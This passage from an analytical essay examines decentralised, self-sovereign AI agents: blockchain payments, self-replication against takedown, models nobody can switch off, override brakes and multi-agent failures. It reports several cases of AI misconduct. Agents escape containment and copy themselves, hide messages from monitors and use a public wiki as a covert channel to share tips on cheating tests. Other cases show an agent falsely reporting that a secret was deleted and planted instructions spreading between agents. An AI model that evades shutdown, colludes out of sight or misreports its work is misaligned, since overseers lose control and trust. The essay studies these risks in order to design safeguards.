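| Immutability | Nobody can edit or erase what is on the blockchain | The contract can keep taking money after the agent has gone |
| Pseudonymity | Accounts have numbers, not names | Investigators see the money move but may not know whose it is, or whether an agent is involved |
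| Trustless transactions | A contract pays automatically once its conditions hold | The agent can hire helpers who would never have trusted it to pay |

Marino and Juels call the resulting dangers autonomy (from sovereignty and immutability), anonymity and automaticity. Automaticity is the least familiar. Criminals have trouble hiring one another because neither side can sue if the other cheats. A smart contract can hold the fee for a batch of stolen passwords and release it on delivery, so the seller doesn't have to trust the buyer or even know that the buyer is software. This works only for jobs whose completion the contract can verify.

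These arguments about agents are hypothetical. People already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts without AI. With an agent, there might be nobody to arrest, and one bad instruction could produce hundreds of schemes instead of one.

Marino and Juels also understate how much control remains. They write that nobody can ever freeze a blockchain account, but later note that the issuers of the stablecoins USDC and Tether can freeze funds selectively. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can also demand identification and refuse suspicious customers. An agent could look for an exchange with lax checks, or avoid exchanges by paying suppliers directly in stablecoins, though it would then depend on an issuer that can freeze its money.

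### A $441,000 tip

A payment can be irreversible even if the agent that made it is easy to stop. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency, with the goal of reaching $1 million, and told it to make no mistakes. According to *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site SolanaFloor, strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts to people on X who asked for help. One user asked for about $320 to treat his uncle, who he said had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all of its more than 50 million tokens, which had a market value of about $441,000.

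Pash traced the mistake to a crash. The agent's software had failed because a tool's name was too long, before it could save the agent's recent memory. After a restart, the agent still had its personality and its habit of buying tokens to give away, but it had no record of the tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

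The loss was smaller than the headline figure suggests. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. By the end of the weekend, trading fees and publicity had brought the agent's wallet back above $300,000. Lobstar Wilde did have an operator, Pash, who restarted it himself. But he couldn't get the tokens back, and if the token had been a more serious one, the recipient might have kept the full value.

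*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a check on the amount or the recipient could have caught the payment without anyone working out what the agent intended. A $1,000 cap would still have allowed the gift the agent meant to make.

### The DAO

In 2016, people reversed a theft from The DAO by changing the whole Ethereum network. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum through smart contracts and contained no AI. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* reports that the fund held 12.7 million ether from 11,000 investors, worth about $150 million and equal to 14% of all ether.

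On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the function that let investors split off with their share. Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker called the function again from inside the first call, collecting ether many times in one transaction. This worked because the function paid out before recording the withdrawal. The attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million.

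Nobody had the authority to order the money back, but The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in a new fund, called a child DAO. According to Cryptonewz (2016), the attacker could not withdraw it until 27 July, which gave everyone else 40 days to act. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded. Meanwhile, Ethereum's users argued about whether to change the network's rules. In *To fork or not to fork* (2016), a post on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision.

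The change took effect on 20 July. Nodes that accepted it moved about 12 million ether, including money the friendly hackers had secured, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. According to the Ethereum Foundation's specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, the change transferred ether out of a list of accounts, so other people's payments since the theft still stood. Fortune's description of it as a rollback of the ledger is therefore misleading. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85% of miners, who then ran the computers that added new blocks, switched to the new rules. Others kept the old rules and became a separate network, Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

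This remedy suited The DAO unusually well because a large share of Ethereum's users had money at stake and the stolen ether sat in known accounts for weeks. Pensioners cheated out of $20,000 by an agent are unlikely to persuade thousands of strangers to change their software. If the agent spends the money as it comes in, there will be nothing left to transfer. And a change to Ethereum's rules can empty an agent's wallet there, but it can't take the agent's money on another blockchain or switch off the machine the agent runs on.

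The people who stayed on Ethereum Classic were also reasonable to worry that a majority able to take money from a thief could take it from anyone.

### Copies that appear faster than people remove them

A program can also be hard to stop because shutting down one copy leaves others running. Allen and colleagues call any autonomous agent that people cannot shut down an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Someone might launch one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape from the environment meant to contain it and copy itself. Such an agent needn't hold its own money or cover its costs, so the term is broader than Qu and colleagues' "self-sovereign agent". One of the survey's open research questions is how to detect and shut down such an agent on a network where nobody has the authority to intervene.

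Qu and colleagues write the condition for a family of copies, or lineage, to last as a race between copying and removal:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Meeting this condition does not guarantee survival, because luck matters a great deal while there are only a few copies. A standard model of births and deaths shows how much. Let each copy produce 0.3 new copies a day on average, and let defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.2 a day. The next thing to happen to any copy is then a removal with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, or a new copy with probability 0.6. Call the chance that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out $q$. Removal ends the lineage at once. After a successful copy there are two lineages, and both must die out, which has probability $q^2$. So:

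$$q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is correct whenever copying is faster than removal. A single copy's lineage therefore has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though the copy comfortably meets Qu and colleagues' condition. With five copies, the chance that every lineage dies out is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13%.

| New copies per copy per day | Removals per copy per day | Chance of dying out from 1 copy | From 5 copies | From 20 copies |
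|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 67% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 93% | 71% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Defenders gain most by acting early, since the same effort that would probably eliminate one copy is almost useless against 20. Even if police took down 90 of 100 copies in one night, the remaining ten would have less than a 2% chance of dying out once takedowns returned to their earlier rate. On average, there would be 100 copies again after 23 days.

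To stop the agents for good, defenders have to remove copies at least as fast as the agents make new ones. They can speed up takedowns or slow the copying, for example with identity checks on people who rent servers. The lineage will then die out eventually, however large it is, but this may take a long time. If, for each existing copy, the agents made 0.2 new ones a day and defenders removed 0.25, the average number of copies would take about 138 days to fall from 1,000 to one, and the agents could do a lot of harm in the meantime.

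The model assumes that copies survive or fail independently, which real ones may not. If they all draw on one wallet, freezing it could stop the whole lineage in a day. But copies that learn from each takedown would become harder to remove, and a backup on somebody's disk could restart a lineage that had died out. Bankruptcy also counts as a removal, and was presumably one reason none of Spore.fun's descendants lasted.

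Tests have not shown that a lineage could keep going in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two conflicting studies from 2025. Neither showed a model repeatedly copying itself without human help while overcoming realistic obstacles, such as the need to find resources and avoid detection. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported a test in which models broke into other machines and set up working copies of themselves there. So by late 2026 models could copy themselves under test conditions, but these tests did not measure whether they could do so faster than hosts removed them while also paying their bills.

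### The No-Off Problem

Even an agent with many copies needs a language model, and a company that hosts the model can cut the agent off. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes a way to build a model that no owner could withdraw. Many people contribute computing power to train it and receive part-ownership in return. Each participant's machine holds only a piece of the model, and people can use it only through the network. Long argues that nobody must be able to collect all the pieces, because anyone with a complete copy could run it more cheaply elsewhere and the part-owners would earn nothing.

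A data-centre company can cut the power to a dangerous model. Here, the model keeps running as long as the remaining machines hold a complete set of pieces. Take a model in ten pieces, with 20 machines holding each piece. If 80% of the 200 machines leave at random, the chance that at least one holder of every piece remains is:

$$(1 - 0.8^{20})^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If four-fifths of the participants left, the model would therefore probably slow down but keep running. If 95% left at about the same time, the chance that a complete set remained would fall to about 1%, but the network could recruit replacements if they left more gradually. The owners also have a reason to stay, because they earn more from a more capable model, and a newcomer can replace anyone who leaves on principle.

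Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could stop a model that is still in training by joining the run and deliberately submitting bad updates until they ruined it. This would work if the network only spot-checked contributions and punished cheats by taking their deposits, since a government could afford to lose many deposits. But it would fail if the network could verify every contribution with little computation, and then the only option might be to disrupt the physical communication lines.

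Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach. Even so, Long thinks the approach would make advanced AI safer overall, because everyone could see how participants had trained the model, no single company would control it, and nobody could take a private copy and strip out its safeguards. Long works at Pluralis Research, which is developing this kind of training, so the favourable conclusion is unsurprising. These benefits would also do little to help anyone shut the model down. Public training data might help people notice that a model was dangerous, but they would still have to persuade its owners to give up their income.

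Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reported in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that no training network was fully decentralised as of July 2025. They noted that running a large open-weight model at scale still required expensive hardware, usually in large data centres, where governments can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such place. Some of the missing parts have since appeared. Hu and Rong mention Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that strangers trained together over the public internet. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) describe a method that transforms the pieces of a split-up model every 30 seconds, so that a piece copied now does not fit one copied later. Using the model this way takes only about 3% longer. These advances are in separate parts of the design and do not yet amount to a leading model that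 nobody can turn off.

### Brakes to fit before launch

Nobody can repair a sealed agent after launch, so its safeguards have to be in place from the start. Allen and colleagues point out that a bad reputation is no substitute for them, because an agent acquires one only after it has done harm. They suggest limits on how much and how often an agent can spend, and circuit breakers that automatically suspend its permissions when it behaves abnormally. Stock exchanges use a similar device to halt trading in a crash.

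A daily limit is most useful when somebody can also stop the agent. If the limit is $2,000 a day and somebody stops a faulty agent after three days, it can lose at most $6,000. If nobody can stop it, the limit only slows the losses, and $441,000 would be gone in just over seven months.

A circuit breaker can act without a person, but its builder must decide in advance what counts as abnormal. A trading agent may have good reason to sell quickly in a crash, and the breaker could stop it from selling while its holdings lose value. A rival might also trip the breaker deliberately. A breaker that monitors only money will miss a thousand phishing emails that cost almost nothing to send. Suspending an agent does not stop a smart contract it has already launched, so Marino and Juels want kill switches in those contracts too.

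Time delays let people cancel an agent's errors before they become final. For example, an agent could make small payments immediately but hold anything above $5,000 for 48 hours. This would suit a fund that gives out grants better than one that trades, because market prices change in seconds. The delay helps only if someone is watching and has the power to cancel.

Giving that power to one person would bring back the corrupt operator whom the builders wanted to remove. A group can share it instead. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes wallets that combine fixed limits on the blockchain with shared signing, in which several parties must cooperate to produce a signature. Consider five people who can pause an agent if any three agree. If each is reachable in an emergency with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least three respond is:

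$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

This is 94% at $p = 0.8$ but only 32% at $p = 0.4$. The group could easily drop from the first figure to the second over several years, as members change phone numbers, lose their keys or stop caring about the project.

Requiring fewer signatures makes the brake more dependable but easier to abuse. The last column below assumes an attacker has a 5% chance each year of stealing a given holder's key or forcing that person to use it.

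| Signatures needed | Usable if each holder is reachable 80% of the time | Usable at 40% | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 32% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 1% | 0.00003% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, but the low risk in the last column depends on the holders being hard to attack together. A single government could compel all five if they live in one country, and one flaw could expose all their keys if they use the same brand of device to store them.

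Every override is therefore also a target for theft or coercion, and how attractive it is depends on what it can do. A key that can only pause the agent is less tempting than one that can move its money, though a thief could still demand a ransom to leave the agent running. Many DAOs already accept this kind of risk. Allen and colleagues note that these DAOs have security councils, small groups that share a wallet and can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud or a takeover.

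A pause must also reach every copy. Switching off one enclave does not stop an agent that is running in 50 others. A smart contract that holds the money for all the copies would cut off their access to it by blocking payments during a pause, but this would not stop copies that had opened their own wallets.

The order in which builders add features also matters. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* points out that each step towards independence removes a different way to stop the agent. When the agent earns its own income, its funder can no longer stop it by withholding money. When an enclave holds its key, its operator no longer controls the key. Each step may look safe because other controls remain, but together the steps remove them all. The paper therefore holds that people need a way to vote to pause the agent before it is allowed to both earn money and copy itself.

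### Pressure on suppliers

A malicious builder will not fit any of these brakes, so only the companies the agent depends on could restrain it. Stablecoin issuers can freeze its money. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers could also hold unusual payments until a person approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint or face scan, but acknowledge that an agent might trick people into approving its requests. The agent could instead keep its savings in ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, but their value would then rise and fall with the market.

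Hosting companies can affect both sides of the copying condition. They can slow the appearance of new copies by checking who is renting a server, and speed up removals by answering abuse reports quickly. Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting. Model providers can close an agent's accounts, but this works only until the agent switches to an open-weight model on hardware it rents itself.

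Qu and colleagues argue that such pressure can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out. That is right for a single agent that sits on a home computer with years of savings, but too pessimistic for a lineage that has to keep copying itself to survive. Defenders need only enough hosts to cooperate, not every host in the world, to push the rate of copying below the rate of removal. By the figures above, a drop from 0.3 new copies a day to just under 0.2 would be enough.

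These companies can also act as overrides, though nobody designed them to, and they have the same weakness as a shared key. A stablecoin issuer that can freeze a fraudster's wallet can also freeze the wallet of an agent that publishes leaks, if a government orders it to. Both the fraudster and the builder of the leak-publishing agent therefore have a good reason to avoid stablecoins, large hosts and commercial models.

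## What goes wrong when many agents interact and nobody runs the network?

In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until both were offering the same biology textbook for $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other charges 25% more because its seller has better reviews. Each rule makes sense alone, so testing either program separately would reveal no fault, but together they raise both prices by about 24% every round. At that rate, a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds.

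*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mentions this case in its study of how agents can cause harm together. It distinguishes three ways for a group to fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation that usually harms somebody else.

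### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each model followed the correct rule for its own country, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two failures for models without the training.

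Capable agents can often solve this problem by talking to each other, so it should shrink as AI improves, except where there is no time to talk. Solving it also doesn't require anyone to be in charge of the network, because a protocol (the network's shared technical rules) can specify which side to use.

Conflict is harder to fix. Five agents might fish a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold. Whatever remains at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and the stock recovers to 50, which is too little for the agents to repeat their catch. If only one agent holds back, it gets fewer fish and the lake still empties.

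Researchers used the GovSim test to see how 15 language models handled sharing a common resource in fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Making agents more obedient would not necessarily help, because each may already be doing what its principal wants. For example, five agents can empty a lake of fish if each faithfully follows its principal's wish for the largest possible catch.

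German petrol stations provide evidence of collusion in a real market. Many adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and margins then rose by 28% in places with two competing stations and by 9% across all places with more than one. These programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, and they didn't need to send each other messages. It is enough for each program to learn that its rival will match any price cut. If the original margin was 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds €1.40 to a 50-litre fill, which few drivers would notice.

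Language models can also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. In one experiment, GPT-4 got 26% of its hidden messages past an equally capable model that was watching for them. The researchers had told it to try, so the result doesn't show that models tend to conspire on their own. Still, reading agents' conversations may not be enough to detect collusion.

### Errors that spread

Groups can also fail because of mistakes that would be tolerable in a single agent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy, which an editor checking one step might accept. A newer model would probably lose less each time, but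 a longer chain of agents could cancel out the improvement.

Someone can also plant an error deliberately. If every affected agent passes a malicious instruction to one new agent per round, the number affected doubles each round, so an instruction planted in a single agent can reach more than a million in 20 rounds. In a simulation with up to a million agents, the number of rounds needed to reach the whole network grew roughly with the logarithm of the network's size.

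Agents can fail together without communicating, because many use the same few models. If 10,000 trading agents share a model that misreads a particular kind of news, they may all sell at once. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research found that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Trading stopped briefly during the crash, which gave people time to react.

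### Which risks grow without an owner

Hammond and colleagues identify seven factors that make group failures more likely. The third column of the table shows how each factor applies to a network that nobody runs.

| Risk factor | Example | Without an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: agents know different things and may mislead one another | A trading agent learns to manipulate a financial benchmark | Payments may be public, but nobody can make an agent disclose what it knows |
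| Network effects: small changes spread through connections | A news story loses accuracy with each rewrite | Nobody can cut a faulty agent off from all the others |
| Selection pressures: some behaviour survives better | Dishonest agents outlast honest ones that go bankrupt | Nobody can ban a profitable but harmful agent |
| Destabilising dynamics: reactions feed on one another | Falling prices trigger more selling | Nobody can pause every market at once |
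| Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or can't withdraw bad ones | Two agents miss a deal that would help both | Smart contracts make promises believable, but also make threats and mistakes hard to withdraw |
| Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that no member has | Several safe models together do what each would refuse to do alone | Nobody is responsible for testing the group |
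| Multi-agent security: groups open new routes for attack | A malicious instruction passes from agent to agent | Nobody can install a repair on every sealed agent |

Without a central operator, the risks that grow most are those that people contain by stopping many agents at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing agents to pause, returning them to earlier strategies, staggering model updates and limiting how many agents may interact. A stock exchange can impose a pause because its members all trade through it. On a blockchain, a developer can build a similar pause into a trading contract, but agents can keep trading through another contract that doesn't have one.

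Decentralisation makes collusion easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. Blockchain transactions are public, so anyone can search them for suspicious prices. But enclaves may hide the agents' conversations, and several apparent competitors may belong to one person. Even if an investigator proves that two agents sealed in enclaves are fixing prices, nobody can order them to stop.

### Miniature economies

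Agents can also develop arrangements of their own. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated 24 small economies, each with six initially identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents had no instructions about whether to trade, cooperate or keep promises. Each started with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus 0.08 each time it used its model, and normally dropped out when it reached zero. Three computer-security puzzles became available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote and send each other energy for up to 25 days.

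The agents made loans, rescued others that were about to run out of energy, and offered work in return for votes. One candidate promised another agent first choice of the puzzles, won the election and gave the work to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Across all 24 worlds, there were only 20 loans and eight completed exchanges of votes for work. The researchers, rather than the agents, had set up the elections. In a separate world without paid work, the agents talked and voted but never sent each other any energy.

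The main comparison covered 12 worlds. In six, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the leader had only a title and software assigned them at random. Leaders who assigned the puzzles gave themselves more of them. Inequality, measured on a scale where zero means complete equality, was 0.085 higher in their worlds (*p* = 0.025). Most of this difference was in the energy agents held, and little was in the number of puzzles they received.

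Worlds with powerful leaders, however, had 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest any agent went without work averaged 4.2 days instead of 5.7. So a rule that gives one agent control over the work can make a group less equal while leaving its members without work for shorter periods.

The economies in these 12 worlds were very poor. The agents earned only 944 units from puzzles but made 18,349 calls to their models, which at 0.08 units each would have used about 1,470. The average agent lasted about 11 days, although its starting energy would have lasted 12 if it had done nothing. Agents with a growing income to share might behave differently.

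Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in the matching worlds, but the agents still competed for work and made 36 promises about who would get it. By contrast, removing the instruction to survive did not stop agents from helping others that were nearly out of energy. Replacing political words such as "leader" with neutral labels did not stop them from competing for office. The actions the software allowed seem to have influenced the agents more than the wording of the prompt. On a decentralised network, smart contracts determine which actions are allowed, so a programmer who writes a rule for assigning jobs may create a powerful leader without meaning to.

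### Moltbook

The best-documented cases outside simulations all had somebody in charge. Moltbook, a social network for agents, has an owner. OpenAI ran the agents that took over a German wiki, and each agent in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment had a human owner. These cases show what can happen when agents interact, but not how much the lack of an operator adds to the harm.

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and calling for the end of humanity. Many ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, a memory and a schedule.

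In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents over nine days. They found 25,376 possible leaks of sensitive information, including 6,128 fragments of agents' private instructions and 572 strings that looked like API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the possible leaks, almost a third, so the total is a poor measure of how careless a typical agent was.

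The researchers also say that 55% of all posts involved schemes to push up a token's price and then sell it. That overstates their evidence, because they found only that 55.5% of posts contained a cryptocurrency keyword. Someone warning about a scam would use the same words. Their count of repeated text is more convincing, because 136 agents posted the same instructions for creating a token called CLAW 2,411 times.

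In a sample of 39,026 posts from 14,490 agents, 18.4% contained language urging readers to act. Such language is riskier among agents than on a human forum because an agent may carry out an instruction as soon as it reads it. Most replies were neutral and few were hostile, but posts with instructions were significantly more likely than others to attract warnings about unsafe behaviour.

So there was some restraint without a moderator, but not much. The sample contained only 5,712 comments, so at least 85% of the posts had no reply in it. A warning also doesn't remove the post, and it may arrive after another agent has followed the instruction. The 18.4% figure is based on a list of words, which can't reliably distinguish dangerous advice from harmless suggestions.

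### Who was posting?

A person can tell an agent what to post, so a strange message on Moltbook may reveal more about its owner than about AI. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of the agents showed signs of belonging to groups each run by a single operator. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) attributed the site's most famous episodes overwhelmingly to people.

Li's method uses OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook. The agent then reads the site and decides whether to post. A person, however, can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were, using the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between them:

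$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours have the same average but give a CoV of 1.44. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as probably autonomous and those above 1 as probably prompted by people. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the first group, 36.8% in the second and the rest in between.

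Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral subjects:

| Subject | Timing of the first account's posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| "Crustafarianism", a crab-themed religion | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | In between |
| A secret language | Too few posts to classify |
| Agents' talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify |

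None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the first accounts, and if Li had picked four classified accounts at random, there would have been a 29% chance that none was autonomous. Many accounts in the middle group may also have run without prompting. For example, an agent that wakes every four hours and posts a random quarter of those times has a CoV of about 0.87, close to the median for all accounts.

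The timing of posts also can't show who thought of their content. A crash or an automated script can make posts irregular without anyone typing a prompt. An agent that posts regularly may be following its owner's standing instruction to preach a new religion. Moltbook's own guide for agents suggested the phrase "my human", so the posts that use it came partly from the guide rather than from the agents or their owners.

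Li also used the aftermath of a security breach to test whether irregular accounts had attentive people behind them. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea, but it is convincing only if the calculation leaves out the shutdown. Otherwise, the shutdown itself could make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with ten four-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap, for example, has a CoV of 1.58.

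Li also reports that human influence halves after about 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. This estimate is based on message length, which fell from 108 words in prompted accounts' opening posts to 19 words two replies down. Message length fell almost as much in threads started by autonomous accounts, from 113 words to 22, so the figures mainly show that replies are shorter than posts.

Evidence that doesn't rely on timing shows human involvement more clearly. The security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Four accounts, apparently under one person's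 control, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents left alone form religions or turn against people, though it strongly suggests that one person with a script can dominate a forum for agents.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos* themselves, so they could see who was giving the orders. They set up six OpenClaw agents with memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

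The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests didn't look obviously harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. An agent called Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. The agents reacted to suspicious wording more reliably than they checked who was asking or what they were about to reveal.

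Some agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup with the researcher's approval and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software. Other agents on a network might have relied on that false report.

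Problems also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful rules to it. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. At other times, agents passed on useful knowledge. Doug taught an agent called Mira to download research papers, and one of them warned the other that a researcher was manipulating it. The two then agreed on a safety policy.

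In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. That would cost only 60 cents at $10 per million tokens. The greater concern is that nothing in the setup would have stopped them. Agents also responded to routine requests by starting background programs with no stopping point.

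Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their 11 main cases don't show how often agents fail. They also describe five cases in which agents resisted, including one where an agent refused more than 14 variations of an attempt to get round its safeguards. The agents also weren't very independent. They usually waited for detailed instructions, and their scheduled tasks often didn't run.

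Owners repaired much of the damage. When a researcher used guilt to pressure Ash into promising to leave the server, its owner told it to stay, and it did. Owners also made mistakes. One shut down an agent called Flux to stop an endless conversation, then learned that a person had been prompting it all along. Sealing the agents would have prevented that mistake, but it would also have prevented anyone from removing the harmful constitution from an agent's memory.

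### The German wiki

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a volunteer-run German site about programming, in May and June 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents were working on a test of web research, which gave them internet access that was supposed to be controlled. They used the wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they shared tips there on cheating in the tests.

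This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents helped one another where their operator didn't want them to. It also harmed volunteer moderators who had nothing to do with the tests. They spent part of June deleting pages while the agents adapted and kept writing.

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, yet the activity lasted about two months. Outside researchers discovered it in late August. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, but the company did not say when it found out. An operator therefore offers little protection if it isn't watching or doesn't tell the people affected.

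The operator still mattered once the story came out. Some agents had signed their pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server records pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Journalists had a company to question, and that company sent the European Commission an incident report. Without an operator, the volunteers could still have deleted the pages or locked the wiki, but they would have had nobody to ask to stop the edits.

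## Who is responsible when such an agent causes harm?

Suppose the agent that takes deposits for non-existent holiday flats has cheated 300 guests of $300 each, or $90,000 in total. The guests would like to know whom to blame, but most care more about getting their money back and stopping the agent from cheating anyone else. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. A court can blame someone who can't afford to repay the guests, and an insurer can repay them without stopping the agent.

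### Finding someone to blame

A company trained the agent's model, volunteers wrote the software around it, a network rented out the enclave, and a woman named Marta wrote the instructions and launched the agent. When each person's part is small, it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

It seems fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. But as Mukherjee and Chang (2025) explain in *Agentic AI*, an autonomous system can make decisions that even its manufacturer cannot reliably predict. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, there is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap in 2004.

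Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled, and so protects its maker. Someone sitting in a self-driving car when it hits a pedestrian may be in this position, and Mukherjee and Chang warn that ordinary users of AI agents could be too.

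Hu and Rong go further, pointing out that all these theories assume a person somewhere in the chain of events, even if blaming that person is difficult or unfair. They argue that a fully decentralised agent may have no such person. In their extreme case, someone uses a pseudonym to launch an agent that has its own wallet, runs on permissionless computers and uses a model that unknown people have altered. They conclude that there is no developer to punish or operator to compel.

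But someone launched even this agent, and that person is just as responsible if a pseudonym makes them hard to find. Marta's lack of control over the agent when it cheated the guests does not excuse her, because she chose to give up control. Similarly, a drunk driver who can no longer steer by the time of the crash is still to blame for having driven.

How much blame Marta deserves depends on what she could have foreseen. An agent that has to earn money to keep running may find that it earns more by cheating. If Marta knew this and still launched the agent with no means of stopping it, she was reckless. Ana, the retired teacher, had less reason to expect harm from maths lessons. If her agent starts selling finished homework, she is to blame for leaving nobody able to correct the agent, which is a lesser fault than selling the homework herself.

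Elish's worry hardly applies to Marta and Ana because, unlike the person in the self-driving car, they decided what controls their agents would have. It would apply to an heir who inherited an agent with no off switch.

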